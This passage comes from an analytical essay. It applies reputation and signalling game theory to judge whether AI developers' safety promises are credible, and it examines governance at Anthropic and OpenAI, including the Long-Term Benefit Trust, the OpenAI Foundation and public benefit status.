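The timing rule extends the 1982 trust model, in which the stakes were equal, and no published theorem applies it to AI developers. The idea behind it is old, though. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studied people who must decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives, when only actions can show reliability. Someone becomes credible by consistently giving accurate information or useful service, and Sobel described when it is then advantageous to exploit that trust. Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987) applied this to politics, where an enemy has an incentive to act as a friend to gain more opportunities later, and the partnership lasts until someone exploits it.

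In an exploratory draft, *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, Kreps (2018) derived a nearly identical condition for a game with no last stage. Alice decides how much to entrust to Bob at each date, and Bob decides when, if ever, to treat her badly. If the scale of their dealings never shrinks, a patient Bob who profits from honest dealing stays honest forever.

Kreps was more interested in a Bob who loses money whenever he behaves well, and who behaves well only to reach a better moment for betrayal. For this Bob, the cut-off is (*B* + 1) ÷ (β*B*), with *B* now measured against the cost of behaving well. With the same values of 3 and 0.9, the cut-off is 1.48, so the stakes must grow by almost half at each stage for him to keep delaying his betrayal. This Bob resembles a developer whose safety promises cost more than the trust they win is currently worth. If such a developer is an imitator, ordinary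 growth will not be enough to keep it honest.

Kreps and Wilson added discounting to their chain-store game with equal stakes, in which an incumbent gives up 1 by fighting a rival and gains *a* in each town that a rival stays out of. If the discount factor β is above 1/*a*, the solution is the same as without discounting, except that the rivals randomise differently. If β is below 1/(*a* + 1), a weak incumbent shares the market the first time a rival enters, so rivals stay out only as long as they have real doubts about whether it is weak. Between those values, the incumbent still fights while many towns remain, but the last few towns are complicated to solve. With *a* = 2, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 0.33.

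The same calculation for the trust game gives a single cut-off. With equal stakes, a trusted imitator waits if β is above (*B* − 1)/*B*, which is 0.67 when *B* is 3, and otherwise betrays at the first opportunity. Adding more stages doesn't change the cut-off. A longer future makes fighting more attractive to an incumbent because it loses nothing when a rival stays out, whereas a developer has to give up the gain from betrayal each time somebody trusts it to keep its reputation.

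An imitator below the cut-off is easy to catch because it breaks the first promise anyone relies on. A patient imitator, or an impatient one in a fast-growing market, is harder to catch.

### When some betrayals are worse than others

The risk threshold *r* can also change from stage to stage. A firm that uses a model to draft letters loses little if the developer has skipped its tests. A government that relies on the developer to keep a dangerous model secure could lose a lot, so it needs to be much surer that the developer will honour its trust.

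The argument that gave the *r*ⁿ rule still works when each stage has its own threshold. The reputation needed is then **the product of the thresholds at all the remaining stages**. This too extends the published result, and it holds as long as the timing rule favours waiting at each stage.

Suppose betrayal at the last stage would be catastrophic, with the audience losing 99 times as much as it would gain from honoured trust. The audience's threshold is 0.99 at that stage and 0.5 at every earlier one.

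| Stages left | Reputation needed if *r* is always 0.5 | Reputation needed if the last *r* is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Imitators are certain to honour their promises only while their reputation is high enough for the next stage. With five stages left, the next stage requires a reputation of 0.063 in the constant case and 0.124 in the catastrophic case. A developer that starts at 0.1 has enough reputation in the constant case but too little in the catastrophic case, where some imitators therefore break their promises with five stages left, one stage earlier than in the constant case.

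Making the last stage even more dangerous would barely increase the shift, because its threshold is already 0.99 and cannot exceed 1. Several dangerous stages in a row would have a larger effect. If the last three stages all had a threshold of 0.99, the first betrayals would come with seven stages left.

A catastrophic last stage has a larger effect on who reaches it. Of 900 imitators, 708 remain unexposed after the stage with five left, 304 after the next stage, and 102 after the one following. About one reaches the last stage with a clean record, compared with 100 in the constant case. An audience that demands near-certainty at the last stage therefore exposes almost every imitator beforehand, at least among the developers it keeps trusting.

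That is comforting only if the audience knows in advance which stage will be catastrophic. If the audience mistakes a catastrophic stage for an ordinary one, imitators have no reason to reveal themselves early, and half of the developers with clean records will betray the audience at that stage. This mistake seems realistic, because the developer is likely to know more than its audience about what its next model can do.

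The calculation also changes when the stakes peak before the last stage. When the stakes are 1, 2, 12 and 4, for example, every trusted imitator betrays at the third stage. The audience should therefore calculate the thresholds backward from that stage, as if it were the last, and ignore the fourth. A developer that keeps its promise at the third stage has shown that it isn't this kind of imitator.

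Growing stakes also hurt committed developers. In the stages where some imitators honour and others betray, the audience must sometimes withhold trust, or every imitator would wait to betray. The chance that it trusts at the next stage must equal the timing cut-off divided by the growth in stakes. With *B* = 3 and β = 0.9, this chance is 74% when the stakes are steady, 37% when they double and 12% when they grow sixfold. So most of the audience may refuse to trust a committed developer with a modest reputation just when the developer's restraint would be most valuable.

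Kreps and Wilson also considered players who meet more often for smaller amounts. The incumbent's reputation depends on how many chances it still has to show toughness, so the period in which rivals test it shrinks towards the last moment. For a developer whose reputation starts at 0.1, with a constant threshold of 0.5, the risky period is the last four stages, which is four years if releases are yearly and four months if they are monthly. Frequent releases give an audience more chances to check on a developer, but they may also shorten the warning the audience gets.

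### Triggers

An event can end imitation by making the future less valuable, betrayal more tempting, or discovery less likely. Here are four such events and what outsiders might notice.

A lead over rivals can make a developer either more or less likely to keep its promises. A developer that is a year ahead can spend an extra month on tests and still be ahead, so its promises are easier to keep. But if the lead is so large that the company no longer needs outside customers or the goodwill of regulators, it gains more from betrayal and faces milder consequences. If the stakes are steady, β is 0.9 and the developer expects a temptation ratio of 3 at the next stage, it will betray if the present ratio is above 3.7. Outsiders might see a developer in this position start to keep its best models for its own use and lose interest in audiences it used to court. Keeping a model back can also be a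 precaution, which is the reason Anthropic gave for limiting access to Mythos Preview, so an observer would want to know what the company was doing with the model internally.

Fear of defeat lowers β, because a company that may not survive has less reason to protect its reputation. Suppose the stakes are steady, *B* is 3, and the imitator values a guaranteed payoff at the next stage at 90% of the same payoff now. It betrays if it thinks its chance of surviving to that stage is below 74%. If it expects the stakes to double, the threshold falls to 37%, so a fast-growing developer can face a serious threat to its survival without changing its conduct. A cash shortage has the same effect as a strong rival. The signs would be tests cut short in the weeks before a competitor's launch, or safety staff laid off after a failed funding round. A committed developer in the same trouble would keep its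 promises and might fail as a result.

The third trigger is a final stage after which no audience matters. Nothing is at stake in the next stage, so any imitator betrays, however small the temptation. An ordinary example is a founder about to sell her company and leave. A more speculative one is a model so capable that its owner would no longer depend on customers, staff or governments. People disagree about whether such a model is possible, but an imitator's timing depends on what it believes. If it expects to build one in three years, it has a very strong reason to behave impeccably until then. Its audience might see little warning beyond leaders who talk about one future system as the only one that matters.

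Finally, an imitator can betray in secret and often keep its reputation if the audience detects only some betrayals. With the same stakes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, *B* = 3 and β = 0.9, and an audience that keeps trusting until it catches a betrayal, the imitator waits until the fourth stage if detection is certain. It starts cheating at the third stage if the chance of detection is 20%, at the second if it is 10%, and at the first if it is 5%. Growing stakes therefore deter hidden betrayal much less than visible betrayal. Evidence of hidden betrayal would come mostly from people inside the company, since outsiders would see a developer that kept all of its public promises.

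All four triggers depend on the developer's private expectations, which outsiders have to infer. Outsiders can observe a funding crisis more easily than a belief that the next model will be decisive, so they are likely to be better prepared for the funding crisis.

### Betraying part of the time

The timing rule assumes that a single betrayal ends all trust. Real audiences are often more forgiving, and a company can break one promise in five without losing its customers.

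Pei (2021), in *Trust and betrayals*, analysed a seller that betrays repeatedly. The seller meets an endless line of buyers, each of whom buys at most once and can see everything that happened before. There is no committed type. Every type of seller would gain from betraying a buyer who trusts it, but some would gain less than others, and only the seller knows which type it is.

Pei set the payoff from betrayal at 1 and the payoff from honouring at 1 − θ, so θ is the cost of honouring. The buyer's risk threshold is the same *r* as before. Pei proved that a very patient seller can earn, on average, almost but not more than:

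(1 − *r*θ) × (1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 − *r*θ₁)

where θ₁ is the cost for the least tempted kind of seller. Take *r* = 0.5, a least tempted seller with a cost of 0.2, and a more tempted one with a cost of two-thirds, which corresponds to a temptation ratio of 3. The least tempted seller can average 0.8, exactly what it would get by always honouring. The more tempted one can average 0.59, although it would get only 0.33 by always honouring. That is as much as it would earn if buyers trusted it 89% of the time and it honoured half of the time.

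It manages this by betraying buyers when its reputation is good and then rebuilding that reputation. In Pei's equilibrium, buyers start out trusting, and both kinds of seller sometimes honour that trust and sometimes betray it. The less tempted seller honours it more often, so each honoured sale improves a seller's reputation and each betrayal damages it. If a seller betrays too often, buyers stop learning from its behaviour and from then on give it only as much business as its record has earned. Near a perfect reputation, the more tempted seller always betrays, because that is when it gains the most from using up its reputation.

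Pei also showed that when sellers do about as well as they can, no kind of seller acts the same way at every opportunity or randomises at every opportunity. Even the best kind sometimes betrays. An observer who waits for one revealing betrayal could therefore misjudge both kinds of developer. She would do better to count how often a developer breaks its promises and check whether the breaches cluster when its reputation is high.

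These results describe the best that a seller can do. The same game has equilibria in which sellers do badly, and Pei's model cannot rule them out. The model also assumes a very patient seller and buyers with a complete record of past conduct, which users of AI models don't have. It shows that a seller can betray buyers repeatedly without ruining its reputation, but not how often this would happen.

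Lenders may also forgive a missed payment because it could have been an accident. In *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, Schmidt (1994) modelled a lender waiting for a cheque that hasn't arrived. The borrower may have decided not to pay, but she may also have forgotten, or the cheque may have got lost in the post. Schmidt assumed that every intended action has a small chance of failing, and that everyone knows this. One missed payment then ruins only a borrower with a poor record. An opportunistic borrower with a good enough reputation can default on purpose and still expect a loan the next time.

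A developer with a strong reputation for safety might similarly pass off a deliberate breach as an oversight. The most trusted company would then have the most freedom to break a promise, and its first betrayal could come well before the simple timing rule predicts. This effect has a limit in Schmidt's model. When accidents are very common (above about 29% in the game he solved), a good record no longer secures the final loan reliably enough for an opportunistic borrower to repay the one before it.

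### Imitators in the laboratory

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested the 1982 theory on people playing for money. One borrower dealt with eight lenders in turn. Each lender chose whether to make a loan, and the borrower then repaid it or defaulted. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but lenders knew the probability that the borrower instead earned more by repaying. These honest borrowers represented the committed type.

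Schmidt gives the payoffs for the version in which 33% of borrowers were honest. In the experiment's currency, an ordinary borrower earned 60 by repaying, 150 by defaulting and 10 if it got no loan. The lender earned 40 from a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and earned 10 by refusing. Relative to no loan, the temptation ratio is 140 ÷ 50 = 2.8 and the lender's risk threshold is 110 ÷ 140 = 0.79. The *r*ⁿ rule predicts that all borrowers repay the first three loans and some ordinary borrowers default on the fourth.

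After many repetitions of the eight-loan game, the players behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Defaults were uncommon early on and rose almost steadily as the end approached. But Camerer and Weigelt found that borrowers repaid more often, and for longer, than the theory predicts. Some lenders also lent to borrowers who had already defaulted, which a strict reading of the theory rules out.

Camerer and Weigelt's explanation was that lenders came to the experiment already believing that some ordinary borrowers would behave honestly anyway. If lenders put that share at 17%, an ordinary borrower's starting reputation in the 33% version rises from 0.33 to 0.44, so the borrower can wait longer before defaulting, and the first predicted default moves from the fourth loan to the fifth. The same figure of about 17% also fitted a version with 10% honest borrowers and another with none.

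That agreement is striking but rests on little data, since each estimate used behaviour from a single period. Schmidt re-estimated the belief, along with several rival explanations, from every move in the experiments. Some of the explanations fitted individual designs well, but the size of the adjustment they needed varied between designs. People may expect some unforced honesty, but these results don't justify applying the 17% figure to AI companies.

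Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, put the theory under more pressure by changing the temptation. They began with roughly the same game, shortened to six loans from a single lender, and then reduced what an ordinary borrower gained by defaulting. The theory makes an odd prediction here. Borrowers should default exactly as often as before, because their default rate depends on what it takes to convince the lender. Lenders should lend *less* often, because a less tempted borrower needs less prospect of future loans to keep it waiting. (With equal stakes and no discounting, the chance of a loan in the later stages is 1 − 1/*B*, so a fall in *B* from 2.8 to 2 would lower it from 64% to 50%.)

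Both predictions failed. Neral and Ochs found that players responded systematically to the new payoffs, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and no belief of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could explain this. Schmidt points out that the two experiments differed in other ways, including the use of one lender instead of eight. Those differences could explain why results differed between the two laboratories, but they could hardly explain the failure within Neral and Ochs's own comparison.

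This result counts against using the model to calculate exact probabilities, including the 37% and 12% chances of trust calculated above. It does less to undermine the prediction that betrayals cluster near the end, which the lending experiments broadly support. Schmidt's review includes a chain-store experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin with a similar outcome. Players built reputations even when the experimenters had not planted incumbents who liked to fight, but their behaviour kept departing from the theory in ways that a hidden belief in such incumbents could not explain.

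The timing rule concerns how the stakes change over time, which none of these experiments varied. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) did vary this, using a two-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experimenters fixed the total amount at stake and varied how much of it was reserved for the second round.

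One theory of cooperation in a two-round game assumes that people differ in how much they like to cooperate. It predicts that players will cooperate more in the first round as more of the money moves to the second, because a good impression becomes more valuable. Beyond a certain point, however, one or both players will defect in the second round in more of the pairs that cooperated at first. This is how an imitator acts, behaving well while the larger prize lies ahead and defecting once it arrives. According to the theory, players earn the most when more than half of the money, but not all of it, is in the second round.

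The experiment confirmed that it was best to start small, with players earning the most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. This is the closest laboratory support for the claim that growing stakes prolong good conduct, though the game had only two rounds and both players were deciding whether to cooperate. Andreoni and Samuelson also warn against taking early cooperation at face value, because when initial stakes are low, a player gives up little by cooperating now in order to exploit someone later.

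Play in the lending experiments became much more predictable with practice. In the version without planted honest borrowers, Schmidt's most flexible model had to treat 45% of moves as random in the first third of the session, but only 17% in the last third. Camerer and Weigelt set aside the first third of each session for this reason, and some of their sessions ran to 90 repetitions of the whole eight-loan game. AI developers and their audiences are playing for the first time, so the early rounds are the better comparison. An imitator could easily betray too early or too late, so a developer that keeps a promise past the predicted date may still be an imitator that has misjudged its own interests.

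## Testing whether an action can separate the two types

An imitator may not give itself away until the most dangerous moment, so an observer would rather know a developer's type beforehand. Developers offer plenty of supposed proof, from expensive safety research to boards that don't answer to investors. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an audience can learn something from this kind of proof, using the job market as his example.

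### Why cost is not enough

An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but can see whether she has a degree. Suppose a degree adds £100,000 to lifetime pay, and the effort of earning it is as bad as losing £60,000 for an able student and £130,000 for a weaker one. Only the able student enrols, so the employer can identify her by her degree, even if she learned nothing useful on the course. If the effort were as bad as losing £60,000 for both students, both would enrol, and the employer couldn't use the degree to tell them apart, even though the able student found it just as hard to earn as before.

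For an AI developer, suppose the audience trusts every developer that takes a certain action and none that doesn't. **The action separates the two types only if the committed developer gains by taking it and the imitator does not.**

Spence's students differ in how hard it is for them to earn the degree. Developers also differ in what they gain from trust, and this difference makes it harder for the audience to tell them apart. An imitator can earn money from trust for a while and then betray it, so it may want trust more than a committed developer does.

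### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and the unit could be a billion dollars. Trust is worth 60 to a committed developer and 100 to an imitator, which gets 40 from honouring trust for a time and 60 from the option to betray it later. Without a safety brand, each would compete as an ordinary company. That would be worth 15 to the committed developer, which would still pay for precautions that earn it no credit, and 35 to the imitator, which would drop them.

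| | Committed developer | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| With the audience's trust | 60 | 100 |
| Without the safety brand | 15 | 35 |
| Most it would spend to win trust | 45 | 65 |
| With trust and an outside veto | 50 | 30 |

Suppose the action is to publicly spend a large sum on something of no other use to the company. If the sum is 40, both types spend it. If it is 50, the committed developer declines, because spending would leave it with 10 instead of 15, while the imitator would still gain by spending. No sum would attract only the committed developer. Only an imitator would spend more than 45, so an audience that understood the payoffs wouldn't reward spending that much, and neither type would do it.

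Now suppose the action is to give outsiders a veto over any decision to drop the promised precautions. The delays and paperwork reduce either type's payoff by 10, and the imitator also loses its option to betray. The committed developer accepts, because it gets 50 with the veto and 15 without it. The imitator declines, because it would get 30 with the veto and gets 35 as an ordinary company. Of the two actions, only the veto separates the types, even though the public spending of 40 is four times as large as the loss from delays and paperwork.

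The veto separates the two types only if it costs between 5 and 45. If it cost less, the imitator would accept it too, and if it cost more, even the committed developer would refuse.

The result also depends on what the imitator could earn without the safety brand. If customers became so wary of ordinary AI companies that it could earn only 25 that way, it would accept the veto and get 30. Since both types would then accept, the veto would be a *binding arrangement*, one that prevents either type from betraying the audience but doesn't reveal which type the developer is.

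For many audiences, it is better if an imitator accepts the veto, because it then has to take the precautions. If it declines, it reveals itself but goes on building AI without them. A regulator might well prefer that it accept, though a researcher choosing an employer might still want to know what her bosses would do if the veto disappeared.

### When a veto might fail

The example assumed that the veto was certain to hold. A real company may be able to get around the veto, abolish it or appoint friendly people to exercise it. An imitator will take that chance into account when deciding whether to accept the veto.

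| Chance that the veto holds | Imitator's payoff if it accepts | Its choice, with 35 as the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | Decline |
| 95% | 33 | Decline |
| 90% | 36 | Accept |
| 50% | 60 | Accept |

The committed developer gets 50 in every row because it never tries to get round the veto. The imitator accepts the veto only if it is less than about 92% reliable. Below that level, both types accept, so the audience can't tell them apart and isn't fully protected. In this example, an imitator would gain by accepting even a veto that fails one time in ten.

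A higher cost can make up for some unreliability in the veto. If the veto cost 40 instead of 10, the committed developer would still accept it, because it would get 20 by accepting and 15 by declining. The imitator would decline if the veto had more than a 42% chance of holding. This is the only case in the example where a higher cost helps, and it helps only because the veto removes part of the gain from betrayal.

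The comparison behind these figures comes from Spence's theory. The veto that may fail is an addition to that theory, and the exact cut-offs depend on invented payoffs.

### Why rising stakes weaken the evidence

Growing stakes give an imitator a reason to wait, as the timing rule showed. They also make it willing to spend more on appearing committed. In the next table, only the value of the option to betray changes. The committed developer never uses that option, so its spending limit stays at 45.

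| Value of betraying later | Most the imitator would spend | Sums that only a committed developer would spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 to 45 |
| 20 | 25 | 25 to 45 |
| 40 | 45 | None |
| 60 | 65 | None |
| 200 | 205 | None |

Plain spending can therefore separate the types when there is little to gain from a later betrayal. A sacrifice a small company made before anyone expected much of it is better evidence of commitment than the same sacrifice by a company on its way to a trillion-dollar valuation. But the strength of this evidence depends on the company's own expectations, and an AI company's founders presumably expect more from it than outsiders do.

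If growth also made honest trust more valuable to the committed developer, that developer would be willing to spend more too. Spending would become informative again only if that value grew by more than the imitator's total gain from trust.

A veto that is certain to hold deters the imitator however high the stakes are, because it removes the option to betray. A veto that might fail has to be more reliable as the stakes rise. To deter the imitator, it must hold 92% of the time when betrayal is worth 60 and more than 99% of the time when betrayal is worth 600. The same board structure could therefore be good evidence about a modest company but weak evidence about an enormous one.

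### Four ways to pay for credibility

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals in AI into four kinds in its brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The four kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
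| Instalment costs | In the future instead of the present | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can offset them | Investment in models that people can interpret |

The examples are CSET's, and applying Spence's test to the four kinds gives quite different results.

**Tying hands** carries a penalty only if the developer breaks its word, so imitators are willing to do it too. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 20, the imitator in the example makes the promise, breaks it later and gets 80. If the penalty is 70, it makes the promise and keeps it, because honouring is worth 40 and competing without the brand is worth only 35. Both types make the promise in either case. The promise protects the audience only if the penalty is larger than the gain from betrayal.

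Legal penalties for AI developers are small by that standard. California's SB 53 caps the fine for breaching a safety framework at $1 million per violation. A single fine would be at most 1% of the $100 million that the hypothetical developer could gain by skipping a month of tests. Losing customers and staff would hurt more, but an imitator already takes those losses into account when it decides when to betray.

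NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that on the day Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary". An imitator could have made the same promise. Amodei made it in front of investors and the press, which makes it harder to reverse quietly, but a developer can still rewrite its promises, as Anthropic did when it removed its pledge to pause.

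**Sunk costs**, such as the plain spending in the worked example, fail to separate the two types for the reason given there. Release delays and refused contracts are mostly sunk costs. The exception is when a committed developer values what it is paying for. Suppose it values safety research at three-quarters of the price, and an imitator values it at nothing. Spending 70 on research then costs the committed developer only 17.5 on balance, leaving it with 42.5. The imitator would be left with 30, so it prefers the 35 it gets without the brand. The two types now face different net costs for the same action, as Spence's students did.

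Real safety research is a weaker signal because it also has commercial uses. It can help make models follow instructions, which customers want, and it can attract talented researchers who want interesting work. An observer would have to look for spending well beyond what those benefits could justify.

**Instalment costs** can be higher for a committed developer than for an imitator. If verification costs 6 a year for seven years, a committed developer pays 42, but an imitator that plans to betray after three years pays only 18. However, the audience can see when instalments stop, so it may get a warning that a single payment wouldn't provide if the developer stops paying before it betrays.

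**Reducible costs** can work like a deposit. A developer that invests in interpretable models recovers the investment only if it later uses what it learns. Suppose a developer puts down a deposit of 70, which it forfeits if it breaks its promise, and having the money tied up costs it 10. The committed developer gets its deposit back and ends up with 50. The imitator would get 20 if it betrays and 30 if it honours, so it declines, and the deposit separates the types as the veto did.

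In the example, the deposit has to exceed 55, which is nearly the whole value of betraying. Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion, and a deposit proportional to what such a company might gain from a decisive betrayal may be more than anyone could set aside.

### The same problem between states

*Demonstrating Restraint* covers the same four kinds of cost, but its players are governments. The United States may soon gain a large enough lead in AI to threaten its rivals' survival, and a rival that fears this might attack first. The United States would like to show that it would not use its lead this way, but an aggressive state would claim the same thing.

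The paper's general conclusion about the four kinds of cost agrees with the worked example. It will be hard to separate the two types of state using costs that only convey information, because an aggressive state could gain so much later that it would be willing to wait. Costs that change what the state will want to do later are more promising, but they are technically hard to arrange and may have to be so large that no government would agree to them.

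Two difficulties carry over to companies. One is what the paper calls the *power shift* problem, which is that a signal has to stay credible even if its sender becomes far more powerful. If AI makes the economy grow enormously, a penalty that seems severe today could be trivial by the time it is due. A $10 billion deposit might restrain a developer now but matter little once its AI system earns that much in a week.

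The other is the *type shift* problem. The paper shows formally that a signal can be credible if types are fixed but fail if they can change, as they may when new people take charge. Suppose an observer is 95% sure that a developer is committed today, and that each year there is a 10% chance that the people in charge stop caring about safety. After five years she should be only 56% sure, even if her first judgement was sound. A binding arrangement, however, can outlast the people who set it up.

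Public promises between states also lack a reliable enforcer. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefit from the breach. Other states can punish the breach only if they still have some power to do so afterward. Similarly, a company's shareholders may not punish it for breaking a safety promise if the breach makes them richer.

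For these reasons the paper also considers *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival afterwards. They are the international equivalent of removing the imitator's option to betray. According to the paper, the prospects for reassurance are better when the rival is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States would gain one, or whether it would abuse that lead. The signal then only has to bring the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack, and a developer's audience has a similar threshold.

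Companies have an advantage over states in making binding commitments, because they can give a trust, a charity or a regulator legal rights that a court can enforce. No court can make a great power keep its promises. Corporate governance is therefore the natural place to look for such commitments. How likely a commitment is to hold depends on who can undo it, how fast, and whether outsiders would notice.

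### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally remove the directors it elects, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. But the trust does not fully control its majority on the board. It elects three of the seven directors by itself, and shareholders elect three, with most of the votes attached to a special share that the founders hold. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control the committee, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from the usual stock-exchange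 rules to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. So in a dispute with the founders, the trustees could be sure of replacing only three directors.

They would also be slow. The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and the law professor Stavros Gadinis told La Nación that it can't determine the everyday decisions of directors or managers. To stop a release, which a company can make in an afternoon, the trustees would have to persuade the board, or replace directors and hope the new board voted differently. The trust could be a useful check on a lasting change of policy but is a poor one on a single rushed decision. A person with the power to stop a release, such as an embedded evaluator with a veto, would fit the worked example better.

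The founders could also dissolve the trust, but all seven would have to agree, along with a majority of the voting shareholders, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to delay a model. Zvi reads the filing the same way, and explains that employees get special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has given away her shares gains less personally from a higher share price, though she may still want her chosen charity to have the money.

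The need for unanimity makes the trust harder to dissolve, because one committed founder could save it. If each founder had an 80% chance of agreeing to dissolve it, and they decided independently, all seven would agree only 21% of the time. But people who have run a company together for years don't decide independently, so the true chance would be higher. Even a 21% chance of dissolution would be too high to deter the imitator in the worked example.

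Outsiders would probably notice if the founders tried. A listed company can't easily hold such an important shareholder vote in secret, and the attempt would be strong evidence about the founders' motives. It would be much harder for outsiders to notice that the trust had stopped objecting. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article co-written with a bot, Zinner (2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. This protects them from dismissal by the company, but outsiders have to rely on the trustees' judgement, and a gradual drift towards agreeable trustees would leave little trace.

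*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the four current trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and someone who studies the universe's expansion. A fifth seat is empty. Zvi calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". People with such careers may be hard to intimidate, but they would still need good technical advice to recognise a betrayal in time.

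The trust's position should grow stronger once the founders leave. Lichtenberg reports that their special share disappears when fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. This helps with type shift, since the trust could restrain unknown successors, but it helps less if the decisive models arrive while the founders are still in charge. Zvi expects the founders to keep control until well after Anthropic expects the most dramatic advances.

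An imitator would have found much of this structure attractive. The founders' share protects them from investors, which benefits a founder who wants power as much as one who wants safety. The trust is a better signal, because a founder who planned a betrayal would rather not have trustees with three guaranteed seats and a reason to ask questions. But the founders kept so many ways to resist the trust that an imitator might have judged the risk acceptable. The trust is some evidence of commitment, and it probably restrains outside shareholders more than it restrains the founders.

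The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, so a founder who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left. The pledge also reduces what she would gain from a betrayal. If breaking a promise raised the value of her shares by $100 million, she would keep only $20 million of it, and a founder with some conscience might break the promise for the larger sum but not the smaller. But the founders' special share lets them keep control after giving nearly everything away, so the pledge is a much smaller sacrifice for an imitator who wants power than for one who wants money.

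### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company on paper. Delaware's attorney general set out the terms of that control when she agreed not to oppose the restructuring in October 2025. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's risk thresholds would allow.

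These powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust. The foundation can replace the whole board, and its committee can stop a release without replacing anyone. But a veto works badly when most of the people who hold it are the people it is supposed to restrain. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The attorney general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board.

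OpenAI has to give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and state officials can go to court to protect a charity's purpose. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to abolish the foundation's control quickly or in secret. A committee that never used its power would attract much less attention, and the same applies to Anthropic's trustees.

OpenAI's restructuring is weak evidence of its type, however strong the terms are. In December 2024 the company proposed a plan under which the nonprofit would have given up control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A developer that needs officials' consent to restructure has a poor alternative to accepting their conditions, like the imitator whose alternative fell to 25, so both types would accept. The terms may still give the audience some protection.

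Formal control can also fail without anyone changing the rules. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees could meet the same resistance. According to NPR, its 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Many of them may care a great deal about safety, but few trustees would find it easy to block a release that thousands of indispensable employees wanted.

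### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance shareholders' interests against other people's. Gadinis gave La Nación the example of Twitter, whose directors felt bound to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

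This legal form makes it easier for a committed developer to honour its promises, because shareholders have a weaker case against directors who give up profit for safety. It does little to stop an imitator from breaking them. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no reasonable person would have approved it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over a failure to balance profit with other interests, and the public that is supposed to benefit can't sue. An imitator could therefore put profit first in most close cases and say that it had balanced these interests.

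Both types gain from adopting public benefit status, so adopting it doesn't separate them. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The status will not determine what the company does then, because it leaves that choice to the directors.

A company can also give up the status. In Delaware this ordinarily takes a board proposal and a majority of the shareholders' votes, which a few large owners can hold between them. If the company is private, outsiders may not notice the change. Musk's xAI, registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada, dropped the status in May 2024, and the public learned of it only in August 2025.

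## Weighing the costly safety choices developers have made

Besides the governance arrangements that limit what a developer can do later, outsiders can look at what it has already given up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all held back models or stopped work, citing safety. Anthropic has also refused customers and gone to court against the US government, and in October 2026 its chief executive defended the company by publishing a list of nine costly choices it had made. Each of these choices is stronger evidence of commitment to safety if an imitator would have been unlikely to make it.

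### Five questions about a sacrifice

An observer can ask the same questions about every case:

1. What did the choice cost the developer?
2. Would an imitator have paid as much?
3. Can outsiders check what happened?
4. Can the developer reverse it?
5. What other motive would explain it?

She uses the answers to estimate how likely a committed developer would be to act this way and how likely an imitator would be. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. Following Bayes' rule, she multiplies her prior odds that the developer is committed by this ratio to get her updated odds.

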